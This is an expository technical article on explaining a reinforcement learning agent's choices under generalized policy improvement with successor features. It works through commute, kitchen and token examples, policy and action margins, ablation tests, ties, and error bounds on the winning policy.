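# Explaining an agent's actions by the base policy that wins generalized policy improvement

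## Successor features and generalized policy improvement

Generalized policy improvement (GPI) is a method in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns how to act from the rewards its actions bring. GPI lets the agent use behaviours it learned on earlier tasks to handle a new task without learning it from scratch. For each available action and each old behaviour, the agent predicts how much reward it would get by taking the action and then following the behaviour. It takes the action with the highest prediction. That prediction always belongs to a particular old behaviour, so each choice can be explained by saying that the agent expected the most reward from taking that action and then following that behaviour.

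*Fast reinforcement learning through the composition of behaviours* (Barreto, Hou and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the method with a commute. An agent travels from home to its office every day and stops for coffee on the way. It has learned three routes. The blue one passes café A, which has good food and ordinary coffee. The yellow one passes café B, which has good coffee and ordinary food. The orange one detours through a park, then passes café A and café B. One day the agent's preferences change so that food matters as much as coffee. It goes straight to café A, then to café B, then to the office, a route it had not learned. Someone who knows the old routes might well ask, at the first corner, why the agent went that way.

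### Action values and successor features

A state is the agent's situation, here its place on the map, and an action is a move it can make there. A policy assigns an action to every state, including states the agent would never reach by following the policy from home. "The blue route" is therefore shorthand for a policy that also specifies what to do in the park. After each action the agent receives a reward, which is a number. Later rewards count for less because each reward is multiplied by a discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, once for every step of delay.

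The action value of a policy combines all of this. Write Qᵢ(s, a) for the total discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows policy i from then on:

Qᵢ(s, a) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

Here E is the expected value, and r₁, r₂, r₃ are the successive rewards. An action value is a forecast of the rewards the agent would receive if it followed policy i after the first action, whether or not it will do so.

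Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, who introduced GPI in its present form, add one assumption about rewards. Each transition from one state to the next has a list of measurable features, φ, and the reward is a weighted sum of them, r = φ·w. The weights w make up the task vector. In the commute the features are distance, coffee quality and food quality, and w records how much each matters today. Putting φ·w in place of each reward gives

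Qᵢ(s, a) = E[φ₁·w + γφ₂·w + γ²φ₃·w + …]
= E[φ₁ + γφ₂ + γ²φ₃ + …]·w = ψᵢ(s, a)·w

The second line follows because w is the same at every step and so comes out of the sum. The bracketed term ψᵢ(s, a) lists the successor features of policy i, which are the expected discounted totals of each feature when the agent takes a in s and then follows the policy.

The derivation splits the value into two parts that change for different reasons. The successor features depend on the environment and the policy, while the task vector depends only on the agent's preferences. When the task changes, the agent keeps its successor features and multiplies them by a new w. The blue route has length 4, coffee worth 3 and food worth 5. On a day when the agent has already eaten and is late, the weights might be −1.5 for distance, 1 for coffee and 0 for food, and the route is worth (−1.5 × 4) + (1 × 3) + (0 × 5) =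 −3. On a hungry day the weight on food rises to 1 and the same route is worth 2. The agent can calculate this without travelling the route again. Barreto and colleagues also give the example of a factory whose production lines stay the same while the prices of its goods change, which changes only w.

A linear reward can represent any single task, since one of the features could be the reward itself. The linear form becomes a restriction when the features are fixed and the tasks vary. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) states that updating w is enough for any task whose reward is in the span of the existing features, meaning that it is a weighted sum of them. If the hungry commuter began to care about noise, and no feature measured noise, no choice of w could represent that preference. The environment must also work as it did before. Zhao and Li (2026), in *Is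 Per-Agent Policy Composition Safe?*, identify this as one of the method's two premises. The other is that a single decision maker chooses the actions. They show that both premises can fail in a team, where each agent's teammates are part of its environment.

The agent usually has to learn ψ, and often w as well. Successor features obey the same kind of recursive equation as action values, with features in place of rewards, so the usual algorithms for learning action values also work for them. The agent can estimate w by fitting weights to observed rewards. Errors in either estimate can cause errors in the action values computed from them.

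### The rule and the winning policy

The policies an agent has stored make up its library, and each of them is a base policy. Given a new task vector w, GPI picks the action in state s by

π(s) ∈ argmaxₐ maxᵢ ψᵢ(s, a)·w

The inner maximum runs over base policies and gives the highest forecast for each action. The outer maximum runs over actions and picks the one whose best forecast is highest. The winning policy is the base policy that attains the inner maximum for the chosen action. The agent needs only the action to move, but the calculation also identifies the winning policy, which takes almost no extra effort to record.

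*Predictive representations* (Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues, 2024), a review of this family of methods, describes a kitchen agent with two policies, one for opening a fridge and one for opening a drawer. Its features are an apple, milk, a fork and a knife. To illustrate the rule with numbers, suppose that the fridge is two steps to the agent's left and the drawer two steps to its right, that the agent collects the contents on arrival, and that γ is 0.9. The new task gives milk a weight of 1, the fork 0.9 and the other items 0. If the agent steps left and follows the fridge policy, it gets the milk on its second step, for a discounted value of 0.9. If it steps right and then follows the fridge policy, it gets the milk on its fourth step, for a value of 0.9³, or about 0.73. The drawer policy's values are calculated the same way, with left and right swapped, and multiplied by the fork's weight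 of 0.9.

| First action | Then the fridge policy | Then the drawer policy | Best forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step left | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.90 |
| Step right | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.81 |

The agent steps left because the fridge policy wins. Two steps later it has the milk. The fridge policy can now earn no more reward, while the fork, four steps away, is still worth about 0.66, so the drawer policy wins and the agent turns round. Over the whole trip the agent collects a discounted total of about 1.43, well above the winning value of 0.90 in the first comparison.

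That gap is not specific to the example. Barreto and colleagues point out that the maximum over base policies is in general not the value of any particular policy. The winning value is the predicted return from following one base policy, which the agent may abandon at the next step. If the predictions are exact, switching policies in this way does no harm, because Barreto and colleagues' central theorem guarantees that the GPI policy does at least as well as every policy in the library, from every state. Carvalho and colleagues and the survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) add the condition that the new task vector be a weighted sum of the training task vectors, but the original theorem holds without it, for any set of policies whose values on the new task the agent can compute.

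Barreto and colleagues describe the commute in a simplified form, in which the agent at home compares the three routes as wholes. Blue comes out best, so the agent sets off for café A, where a new comparison favours orange. The full rule compares combinations of a first move and a policy to follow afterwards. One combination is "go to café A, then follow the orange policy", which is the best route because the orange policy continues from café A to café B. Under the full rule, orange therefore wins at home already, even though the orange policy itself would have set out through the park. The first move is the same in both versions, but the explanation differs. The winning policy is the one with the best forecast once the agent has taken the chosen action, even if that policy would have chosen a different action.

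### Where the method came from

Successor features generalize the successor representation, which Dayan (1993) introduced in *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning*. Dayan treated two states as similar, for predicting reward, to the extent that similar states follow them. The successor representation therefore describes a state by how often the agent can expect to visit each state after it under a given policy, with later visits discounted. This works for a modest number of discrete states but becomes unwieldy when the state space is large or continuous. Successor features avoid this problem by counting features instead of states, and Dayan's version is the special case in which each state has its own feature.

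The improvement step comes from Richard Bellman's policy improvement theorem of the 1950s, which states that an agent that always takes the action with the highest value under a single policy does no worse than that policy. Barreto and colleagues extended the result to a set of policies and combined it with successor features so that evaluating the whole set on a new task would take little computation. The rule has hardly changed since, and *Full-Gradient Successor Feature Learning for Multi-Task Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives it in the same form, over a library of stored policies.

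Neville Mehta and colleagues had combined the two ingredients in 2008, but in a setting where a single number, the average reward, measures how good a policy is. In that setting, the agent can compare its policies once, at the start, and follow the best one until the task changes. A GPI agent compares its policies again at every step. An explanation such as "it is following the fridge policy" would therefore cover everything the first agent did on a task, but only one action of a GPI agent, whose next action would need its own explanation.

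A rule can also choose a policy afresh at every step and still be easier to explain than GPI. Zhao and Li describe such a rule for teams, which finds the stored policy with the highest value in each state and takes the action that policy would take. GPI instead searches over all actions, including those that no base policy would take in that state, so the winning base policy explains the action less directly.

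### Two standards for an explanation

Suppose the kitchen agent steps left and the explanation given is "The fridge policy won, with a forecast of 0.90." This explanation makes one claim about how the agent chose and at least implies another about what will result from the choice, and either claim can be true without the other.

The first claim is about faithfulness to the computation, which means correctly reporting what determined the agent's choice. The term comes from research on language-processing models. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an interpretation faithful if it accurately reflects the reasoning process behind a model's output, and they insist on separating faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the interpretation. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) makes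 the same distinction, so the usage has been stable.

An explanation is accurate about consequences if its predictions about what follows the action are true. Suppose someone has emptied the fridge and the agent's successor features don't reflect this. The table above stays the same, so the agent still steps left and the explanation is still faithful to its calculation, but there is no milk. An explanation can also be accurate about consequences without being faithful. If the fridge is full, an onlooker who assumes that the agent always goes left first would correctly predict that it will get milk and then a fork, but would be wrong about why it went left.

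Earlier work in reinforcement learning has drawn similar distinctions. Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020), in *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, explain an action by the future states the agent expects to visit. They learn a map of those states alongside the action values, with matching updates, so that in the simplest setting the map reproduces the values exactly. The map shows what the agent learned in training. As they note, this can differ from what happens when the agent runs, because the environment is random or has changed since training, or because the learning method is biased. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, draw a finer distinction between explanations of an agent's behaviour, of the outcomes of that behaviour, and of predictions about those outcomes. They argue that explanations which blur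 these together can be misleading or incorrect. In their terms, naming the winning policy explains behaviour by citing a prediction, which the outcome may not match.

With GPI, an explanation can also mislead when the values are correct. Even with a full fridge and exact successor features, a listener who hears that the fridge policy won may expect the agent to fetch the milk and stop, but the agent goes on to the drawer. The forecast of 0.90 was correct for stepping left and then keeping to the fridge policy, which the agent did not do. The explanation is therefore accurate about consequences if the speaker offers the forecast as a conditional, but not if the speaker offers it as a prediction of what the agent will do.

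Faithfulness looks like the easier standard for GPI to meet, since the calculation that selects the action also identifies the winner. But Jacovi and Goldberg argue that a claim that a model is interpretable by design still needs checking. The explanation can be unfaithful if the agent acted randomly in order to explore, as agents often do in training, because no base policy's forecast explains a random action. A developer might also recompute the winner afterwards with newer estimates than the agent had at the time. Even a correct report covers only the last stage of the computation, the comparison of forecasts, and doesn't explain how the agent obtained its successor features.

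Jacovi and Goldberg also hold that a method should be able to explain a model's mistakes as well as it explains its successes. For the agent at the empty fridge, a faithful explanation must therefore include the false forecast of 0.90. A corrected figure would describe the kitchen more accurately but would not explain why the agent stepped left.

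## What the winning policy and the margins say about an action

About the shortest explanation of a GPI agent's step names the winning policy and its forecast, as in "The fridge policy won, with a forecast of 0.90." A fuller explanation would add how close the comparison was and which features decided it. We assume for now that every forecast is exact, because forecast errors raise separate problems.

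### Two margins

Let a be the action the agent chose in state s, and let k be the winning policy. Two differences measure how close the choice was:

policy margin = Qₖ(s, a) − the highest Qⱼ(s, a) of any other policy j

action margin = Qₖ(s, a) − the highest Qⱼ(s, b) of any policy j and any other action b

For the kitchen agent's first step, the policy margin is 0.90 − 0.66 = 0.24, which is the fridge policy's lead over the drawer policy. The action margin is 0.90 − 0.81 = 0.09, which is the lead of *left* over *right*.

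The policy margin is the reward the agent would lose if it stepped left and then followed the drawer policy instead of the fridge policy. Both futures begin with a step left, so the policy margin can't measure how strongly the agent preferred left to right. The action margin measures that preference. Someone who hears that the fridge policy "won by 0.24" will probably think left beat right by 0.24, but left's actual lead was less than half that.

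Both margins are amounts of reward, so their size depends on the units. Zahavy, Barreto and colleagues (2021) point out in *Discovering a set of policies for the worst case reward* that rescaling the rewards leaves the optimal policy unchanged, and the same is true of GPI's choice. If the weights on milk and forks both doubled, the two margins would double and the agent would behave as before. A margin of 0.09 therefore means little except in comparison with the forecasts it came from or with other margins on the same task.

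### A worked example

An agent collects red and blue tokens. The two features count them, so (8, 4) means eight red tokens and four blue ones. On the new task every token is worth 1, so the task vector is w = (1, 1). Rewards are not discounted, which is safe because every episode ends within three moves. The library holds two base policies, each optimal for the task on which the agent learned it. Only red tokens counted in the task for π₁, with w = (1, 0), and only blue tokens counted in the task for π₂, with w = (0, 1).

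At the start the agent has three actions:

- L leads to a choice between 10 red tokens and 2 blue ones, which ends the episode.
- R leads to a choice between 3 red tokens and 10 blue ones, which also ends the episode.
- M pays 1 red token and 4 blue ones at once and leads to a second state. There, q pays 5 blue tokens and ends the episode, while p pays 6 red tokens and leads to a last choice between u, which pays 1 red token, and v, which pays 4 blue ones.

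From the start, π₁ would take L and then the 10 red tokens, because M would get it only 8. In the second state it would take p and then u. π₂ would take R and then the 10 blue tokens, because M would get it only 9. In the second state it would take q, because p followed by v yields one fewer blue token. Neither policy reaches the second state by its own choices, but the forecasts for M depend on what each would do there.

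The table gives the successor features and the value of every action under each policy.

| State | Action | Then π₁ | Then π₂ | Best forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | L | (10, 0), worth 10 | (0, 2), worth 2 | 10, from π₁ |
| Start | M | (8, 4), worth 12 | (1, 9), worth 10 | 12, from π₁ |
| Start | R | (3, 0), worth 3 | (0, 10), worth 10 | 10, from π₂ |
| After L | 10 red | (10, 0), worth 10 | (10, 0), worth 10 | 10, tie |
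| After L | 2 blue | (0, 2), worth 2 | (0, 2), worth 2 | 2, tie |
| After R | 3 red | (3, 0), worth 3 | (3, 0), worth 3 | 3, tie |
| After R | 10 blue | (0, 10), worth 10 | (0, 10), worth 10 | 10, tie |
| Second state | p | (7, 0), worth 7 | (6, 4), worth 10 | 10, from π₂ |
| Second state | q | (0, 5), worth 5 | (0, 5), worth 5 | 5, tie |
| Last choice | u | (1, 0), worth 1 | (1, 0), worth 1 | 1, tie |
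| Last choice | v | (0, 4), worth 4 | (0, 4), worth 4 | 4, tie |

GPI takes M, then p, then v. The explanation of each step would draw on these facts:

| State | GPI takes | Winning policy | Policy margin | Action margin | π₁ would take | π₂ would take |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | M | π₁ | 12 − 10 = 2 | 12 − 10 = 2 | L | R |
| Second state | p | π₂ | 10 − 7 = 3 | 10 − 5 = 5 | p | q |
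| Last choice | v | tie | 4 − 4 = 0 | 4 − 1 = 3 | u | v |

The agent ends up with 7 red tokens and 8 blue ones, worth 15 in total. Following either base policy from the start would have earned it 10.

A listener who guessed the agent's action from the name of the winning policy would have been wrong both times in this episode. At the start, π₁ wins with an action that neither policy would take. In the second state, π₂ wins with p, although π₂ would take q and π₁ would take p.

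### The difference feature by feature

A margin is the difference between two values, each of which is a sum of successor features weighted by w. If the winning action-policy pair has successor features ψ and the pair it beat has ψ′, the margin is (ψ − ψ′)·w. This sum has one term per feature, and each term is that feature's contribution to the margin.

*Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning via Embedded Self Predictions* (2020) argues for comparisons of this kind because an agent's predicted values alone give little insight into its preference, whereas a person would explain a preference by contrasting what is likely to follow from each option. It adds that such an explanation is sound only if the agent actually uses the feature predictions to form its preferences. The agents in that paper do so by feeding their predictions into a non-linear function, which makes it hard to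 say how much each prediction contributed. In GPI with successor features, the function is a weighted sum, so the contributions add up exactly to the margin. This breakdown is closely related to reward decomposition, which splits the reward itself into named parts.

At the start of the token example, M followed by π₁ beats both L and R by 2, but for opposite reasons. Against L followed by π₁, the difference is (8, 4) − (10, 0) = (−2, 4), so the agent gives up 2 red tokens for 4 blue ones. Against R followed by π₂, the difference is (8, 4) − (0, 10) = (8, −6), so the agent gives up 6 blue tokens for 8 red ones. Someone who expected L needs to hear about the blue tokens and someone who expected R about the red ones, so reporting only the action margin of 2 isn't enough for either.

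The policy margin can also be broken down by token colour. M followed by π₁ differs from M followed by π₂ by (7, −5), because after M the red-seeking policy would collect 7 more red tokens and 5 fewer blue ones. This explains why π₁ beat π₂ as a continuation of M, but it doesn't give a reason for taking M.

The breakdown also shows how far the agent's preferences could change before it chose differently. Suppose a red token is still worth 1 but a blue one is worth x. M's lead over L is then −2 + 4x, which is positive when x is above 0.5, and its lead over R is 8 − 6x, which is positive when x is below about 1.33. The agent takes M when x is between those two values. This range is often more useful than the margin because it shows which preferences the action depends on.

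These explanations are only as informative as the features they use. Tokens are easy to understand, but an agent might learn features that mean nothing to a person, and the breakdown would then be exact but useless. *Contrastive Explanations* uses hand-designed features and acknowledges that this is controversial in deep learning.

In one special case, the name of the winning policy already gives most of the breakdown. In *Constructing a Good Behavior Basis for Transfer Using Generalized Policy Updates*, Alver and Precup (2021) study libraries in which each policy collects one feature and leaves the others alone. They show that, in a deterministic environment where this is possible, each policy's successor features are zero except for its own feature. Saying that the milk policy won would then mean that the agent expected only milk from it. The token policies don't have this property after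 M, because M gives 4 blue tokens to any agent that takes it, even one that then follows the red-seeking policy.

### What the winner's value assumes

The forecast of 12 for M is based on the agent following π₁ from then on, taking p and then u. The agent actually takes p and then v and earns 15, which is better than its first forecast, as happened when the kitchen agent turned round for the fork.

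The assumption is older than successor features. *Online Planning Algorithms for POMDPs* (2014), a survey of planning methods for agents that can't fully observe their surroundings, describes rollout, in which the agent estimates the value of each action assuming it will follow a fixed initial policy afterwards, takes the best action, and repeats the calculation at the next step. In 2004 Chang, Givan and Chong extended this to a set of initial policies, using the maximum over the set as each action's value. This is the GPI rule, so explanations of actions chosen this way would need the same caution.

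With exact values, the winning policy's forecast is a lower limit on the total the agent can expect. Thakoor, Rowland and colleagues (2022) restate the theorem behind this in *Generalised Policy Improvement with Geometric Policy Composition*, and the token example shows why it holds. After taking M, the agent has 5 and a forecast of 7 more, from p followed by π₁. That option is still in the table at the second state, so the agent will choose it or something at least as good. It chooses p followed by π₂, worth 10, which raises its expected total from 12 to 15. The old plan is still available at every later step, so the expected total can rise but never fall. In a random environment this is true on average, though an unlucky episode can still end below the forecast.

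Thakoor and colleagues add that if the GPI policy's values don't exceed the best forecasts anywhere, the policy is optimal. But a policy can also be optimal when its values do exceed them. In the token example, 15 is the most that any policy could earn, and the forecast for M was still 3 too low. So a gap between the forecast and the outcome doesn't show that the agent chose badly.

However, a low forecast can lead the agent to a worse action. Suppose a blue token is worth 2 instead of 1. M is now worth 16 if π₁ follows and 19 if π₂ follows, while R followed by π₂ is worth 20. The agent takes R and earns 20. It could have earned 23 with M, p and v, but no single base policy takes p and then v, so the comparison doesn't include that value. "R beat M by 1" would describe the forecasts correctly, even though M was the better action.

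Thakoor and colleagues' method reduces this problem by giving the agent forecasts for plans that switch from one base policy to another at random times. They tested it on a simulated four-legged robot with four base policies, each for moving in one direction, and a reward only for reaching a target area. Standard GPI reached the target in about half of the episodes, and the version that allowed one switch reached it in nearly all of them. When the target lies ahead and off to one side, walking in any single direction misses it, so every standard forecast and both margins are close to zero even though the robot can reach the target.

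### Why the agent may not act as the winner would

The agent may take an action that the winning policy would not take. At the start of the token example, π₁ would take L and π₂ would take R, but the agent takes M. Alver and Precup note that, in general, the action GPI selects in a state may not match the action of any base policy there. They conclude that GPI can in principle produce many more policies than an agent could by calling on its base policies one after another.

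Barreto, Borsa and colleagues (2021) make the same point in a more practical setting in *The Option Keyboard*. They compare learned skills to piano keys and combinations of skills to chords, each specified by a vector of weights. They combine the goals behind the skills rather than the behaviours themselves, because a mixture of two good ways of grasping an object may well fail to grasp it. GPI then produces a behaviour for the combined goal, and in general this behaviour can't be described as switching between the original skills, such as following π₁ first and then π₂.

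Other rules do fit that description. Zahavy and colleagues describe a set-max policy, which finds the one base policy with the highest expected value from the starting states and follows it throughout. In the token example it would earn 10, whichever policy it chose. Zhao and Li's rule for teams, which allows only the base policies' own actions, would also earn 10, because it can never take M. Zahavy and colleagues prove that GPI always does at least as well as the set-max policy. In this example GPI does better by taking M, which we couldn't predict just from knowing which base policy won.

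Still, the chosen action is always the best first step for an agent that will follow the winning policy afterwards, because the winning forecast is the highest in the whole table for that state and therefore the highest in the winner's own column. On the new task, π₁'s own choice of L is worth 10, and M followed by π₁ is worth 12. π₁ takes L only because it comes from a task where blue tokens counted for nothing. "π₁ won" therefore means that the agent found the best single change to π₁'s behaviour, and that no other policy with a single change had a higher forecast. When the agent's action differs from the winner's own, it is either better than the winner's or equally good.

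In the coffee and food experiment that accompanied Barreto and colleagues' commute example, the agent had learned one policy that sought coffee and one that sought food. On a new task, it had to collect coffee while avoiding food, and it managed this reasonably well without ever having learned to avoid anything. Suppose it steps around an item of food and the coffee policy wins. The winning policy's name doesn't explain the detour, because the coffee policy ignores food, but the feature breakdown does, since it would show about the same amount of coffee as the direct route and less food.

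### Removing a policy

If someone says that the agent took an action because of π₂, we can ask what the agent would have done without π₂. Researchers who study the internals of neural networks often ask this kind of question. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of that field, calls a component necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour disappears when the component is removed, and sufficient if the behaviour occurs when only that component is active. Both tests are easy to run with GPI. We delete one policy's column from the table to test necessity, or every other column to test sufficiency, and then choose the action again.

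The winning policy always passes the test of sufficiency. Its highest forecast is for the chosen action, so an agent with only that policy in its library would choose the same action, unless another action tied for the highest forecast.

The test of necessity gives different results in the two states. Without π₁, the forecasts at the start are 2 for L, 10 for M and 10 for R, so M, which was the clear choice, ties with R. In the second state, π₂ wins. Without it, the forecasts are 7 for p and 5 for q. The agent still takes p, so π₂ was not necessary.

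The margins partly predict these results. Removing the winner lowers the best forecast for the chosen action by exactly the policy margin, and it can't raise the forecast for any other action. So if the policy margin is smaller than the action margin, the agent will always make the same choice without the winner. This is the case in the second state, where the policy margin is 3 and the action margin is 5. If the policy margin is equal or larger, the two margins alone don't determine whether the choice would change. At the start both margins are 2, and removing π₁ produces a tie. If R were blocked, both would still be 2, but the agent would still choose M without π₁, by 10 to 2. For the kitchen agent's first step, the policy margin of 0.24 exceeds the action margin of 0.09, and the agent would turn right without the fridge policy, so the winner was necessary there.

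Over a whole episode without π₂, the agent still takes M, p and v and earns 15. Ordinary policy improvement on π₁ alone, with a fresh choice at every step, is therefore enough to produce the original episode, even though the winner changed from π₁ to π₂ along the way. Barreto and colleagues note that GPI reduces to ordinary policy improvement when one policy dominates all the others, but here the two produce the same episode although neither policy dominates. Without π₁, the agent earns 15 if it breaks the tie at the start by choosing M, and 10 if it chooses R.

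π₂ can have a part in the choice of p even if removing π₂ would leave that choice unchanged. Mueller (2024) explains why in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, with an example from the philosophy of causation. Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle, and either rock would be enough to break it. If either throw is removed, the bottle still breaks, so a test that removes one cause at a time finds no cause. In a variant, Suzy's rock arrives first, so Billy's would have mattered only if hers had missed. The second state resembles the variant. Both policies favour p over q, but GPI keeps only the maximum, so π₁'s forecast of 7 is irrelevant unless π₂, which forecasts 10, is removed.

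Language models contain backups of this sort. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) discuss how GPT-2, a small model, completes a sentence in which John gives a drink to someone and the right answer is Mary. Three components are largely responsible for supplying the name. Removing all three reduces the model's preference for the right name by only 0.28, from 2.57, because eight other components compensate. Removing these backups as well does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate effects. Gong and colleagues therefore recommend measuring each component's effect again after removing the main ones. They prove that measuring single components in the intact model can fail to distinguish a dormant backup from a component that does nothing.

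The effect of removing a policy from GPI is much easier to interpret than the effect of deleting part of a network. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) describes how later parts of a network adjust when a researcher deletes an earlier one, so the deletion can understate that part's importance and misattribute what it did. In GPI the remaining forecasts don't change, and the table also shows the backup, which is the runner-up's forecast for p. To find the smallest group of policies on which an action depends, one can remove policies in order of their forecasts for that action, highest first, until the choice changes. This order works because another action can take over only when every higher forecast for the chosen action is gone. In the second state, the choice stays the same as long as at least one policy remains.

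"π₂ won, by 10 to 7" describes the computation accurately, but "the agent took p because of π₂" wrongly suggests that the choice depended on π₂. A better explanation is that p beats q whichever of the two policies the agent follows afterward, and that its lead is larger under π₂.

### Ties and near-duplicate policies

The two policies tie at the last choice. Both forecast (0, 4) for v, because v ends the episode and leaves nothing for them to do differently. Every action that ends an episode therefore has a policy margin of zero, even when the choice of action is clear. The action margin here is 3, and the whole explanation is that v yields 4 and u yields 1. Software may still name a winning policy, but the pick would be arbitrary. For instance, the algorithm in *Full-Gradient Successor Feature Learning for Multi-Task Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* uses GPI to select a single earlier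 policy from its library, so it has to break ties by some rule unrelated to the policies' forecasts.

The tie between M and R without π₁ is less stable than the tie at v, which would hold under any weights. M followed by π₂ yields (1, 9) and R followed by π₂ yields (0, 10), and these are worth the same only because red and blue tokens have equal value. If blue tokens were worth slightly more, the agent would take R. The feature breakdown distinguishes the two ties, since the difference is (0, 0) at v and (1, −1) for M minus R.

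GPI's guarantee holds however the agent breaks ties between actions, and the rule as Thakoor and colleagues define it even allows a random choice among the best. But actions with equal forecasts can have different results, as with M and R, which yield 15 and 10, so the tie-breaking rule can matter a good deal to what happens next. The rule is then part of the reason for the action, and a complete explanation has to include it.

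Near-duplicate policies cause a similar problem without an exact tie between actions. Suppose the agent had also learned a policy on a task where red tokens were worth 1 and blue ones 0.1. That policy would make the same choices as π₁ in every state. With both in the library, the policy margin at the start falls from 2 to 0, while the action margin stays at 2. Removing either policy alone changes nothing, so neither is necessary, but removing both would bring back the tie between M and R. The agent's reasons for taking M are the same as before the second policy was added.

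A small difference between policies can also change which one is credited with an action. A third policy, from a task where blue tokens were worth 0.28, would match π₁ everywhere except at the last choice, where it would take v instead of u. Its forecast for M is 15, so it would win at the start with a policy margin of 3 over π₁ and an action margin of 5. The agent would behave exactly as it did with two policies, but the winner and both margins would be different.

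One remedy is to group policies whose successor features for the chosen action are nearly the same, give the group a common name, and measure the policy margin against the best policy outside it. Another is to keep duplicates out of the library. *Flexible Decomposition Algorithms for Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Problems* (2013) describes an algorithm that searches for a case its stored policies handle inadequately, adds a policy for that case, and stops when it finds no more. Zahavy and colleagues use a similar procedure, in which each new policy solves the task on which the current library does worst. They found that the resulting policies behaved in visibly different ways. Neither procedure guarantees a wide policy margin at any particular step, because policies that differ greatly elsewhere can still agree on everything that follows one action, as π₁ and π₂ do after q.

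## When the predicted values are wrong

A trained agent rarely has exact values like those in the token example. It chooses its action using predictions, written Q̃ᵢ(s, a), and any explanation of that action has to cite them. Errors in the predictions can change which action the agent takes, or change which policy wins without changing the action.

### What the theorem guarantees

Barreto and colleagues state their central theorem for predictions that contain errors. Let the approximation error ε be the largest gap between a predicted and a true action value, over all states, actions and base policies. If the agent applies GPI to its predictions, and Q_GPI is the true value of the resulting policy, then for every state and action

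Q_GPI(s, a) ≥ maxᵢ Qᵢ(s, a) − 2ε/(1 − γ)

With exact predictions, the last term is zero. Otherwise, the GPI policy may do worse than the best base policy, but only by a limited amount. In the paper's navigation tasks, γ is 0.95, so the limit is 40ε.

If the agent overestimates one action's value by ε and underestimates another's by ε, it may prefer the first even though that action is worth almost 2ε less. If it made such a mistake at every step, its discounted losses would add up to 2ε(1 + γ + γ² + …), which equals the loss term, 2ε/(1 − γ).

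The proof compares B(s, a), the highest true value of any base policy, with B̃(s, a), the highest predicted value. No prediction is off by more than ε, so B̃ is always within ε of B. Suppose the agent takes a in state s, collects one real reward, and is then credited with B̃ for the action GPI picks in the next state. GPI picks the action with the highest B̃, so the credit is at least B̃ for the action that base policy i would take there, and therefore at least i's true value minus ε. The credit comes one step later, so γ discounts it and its error, and the reward plus the discounted credit is at least Qᵢ(s, a) − γε. This holds for every i, so the total is at least B(s, a) − γε, and hence at least B̃(s, a) − (1 + γ)ε.

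Putting one real step in front of the prediction thus lowers the estimate by at most (1 + γ)ε. Another real step lowers it by at most γ times that amount, the next by at most γ² times, and so on. Once every step is real, the estimate equals the true value of the GPI policy, so that value is at least B̃(s, a) − (1 + γ)ε/(1 − γ). Since B̃ is at most ε below B, the true value is at most 2ε/(1 − γ) below B(s, a).

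Barreto and colleagues note that policy improvement on a single policy carries the same penalty. A larger library therefore doesn't weaken the guarantee unless it raises ε.

The token example has no discounting, so 1 − γ is zero and the formula gives no limit. In *Risk-Aware Transfer in Reinforcement Learning using Successor Features*, Gimelfarb, Sanner and colleagues (2021) prove a version for episodes of fixed length, in which the loss is at most 2ε for each remaining step. With three moves and an ε of 1.5, the agent might earn up to 9 less than the best base policy.

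The guarantee concerns only the agent's return. Its proof uses the highest predicted value for each action, regardless of which policy supplied it. The guarantee would be the same if errors gave the wrong policy the highest value at every step, so it does not ensure that an explanation names the right policy.

### When a margin is large enough

That assurance has to come from the margins. The two conditions below follow from the definition of ε by subtraction, though they are not part of the published theorem.

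Suppose policy k has the highest prediction for the chosen action a. Its true value is at least Q̃ₖ(s, a) − ε, and the true value of any other policy j is at most Q̃ⱼ(s, a) + ε. Therefore

Qₖ(s, a) − Qⱼ(s, a) ≥ predicted policy margin − 2ε

If the predicted policy margin is above 2ε, k is the best base policy to follow after a. By the same subtraction, if the predicted action margin is above 2ε, the agent would also have chosen a with exact values. The explanation "the agent took a because k won" requires both conditions. Even then, a is only the correct GPI choice for this library, and a better action may be available.

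In the token example, both margins at the start are 2. If ε is 1.5, a margin must exceed 3 to rule out a change, so errors could change the winning policy or the action. The table shows two sets of errors, none larger than 1.5, that lead to different results. All predictions not listed in the table are correct.

| | Exact values | Wrong winner | Wrong action |
|---|---|---|---|
| M, then π₁ | 12 | 10.5 | 10.5 |
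| M, then π₂ | 10 | 11.5 | 10 |
| L, then π₁ | 10 | 10 | 11.5 |
| R, then π₂ | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Agent takes | M | M | L |
| Winning policy | π₁ | π₂ | π₁ |
| Policy margin | 2 | 1 | 9.5 |
| Action margin | 2 | 1.5 | 1 |

In the "wrong winner" column, the agent still takes M, and it still earns 15 if its later predictions are good enough. But the explanation is now wrong, because a listener would hear that π₂ was the best policy to follow after M, when π₁ was better by 2.

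In the "wrong action" column π₁ wins, just as it does with exact values, but the agent takes L and earns 10. The policy margin of 9.5 is far above 3, which guarantees that π₁ is the best policy to follow after L, but the action margin of 1 is too small to guarantee that L is the best action. Someone who judged these explanations by their policy margins would have most confidence in the one case where the agent chose badly. The theorem wouldn't reveal the mistake either, since each base policy would also have earned 10.

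Conversely, if a true margin is above 2ε, errors within the limit cannot change the result. In the second state of the example, the true action margin is 5, so the agent will take p despite any such errors. The policy margin there is exactly 3, so they can at most produce a tie between π₁ and π₂.

The winner may still be correct when the margin is below 2ε, because the worst case requires two large errors in opposite directions. Also, ε is the maximum error over all states, including those irrelevant to the current decision. If we knew the predictions for k and j in this state were off by at most eₖ and eⱼ, a margin above eₖ + eⱼ would be enough to confirm the winner.

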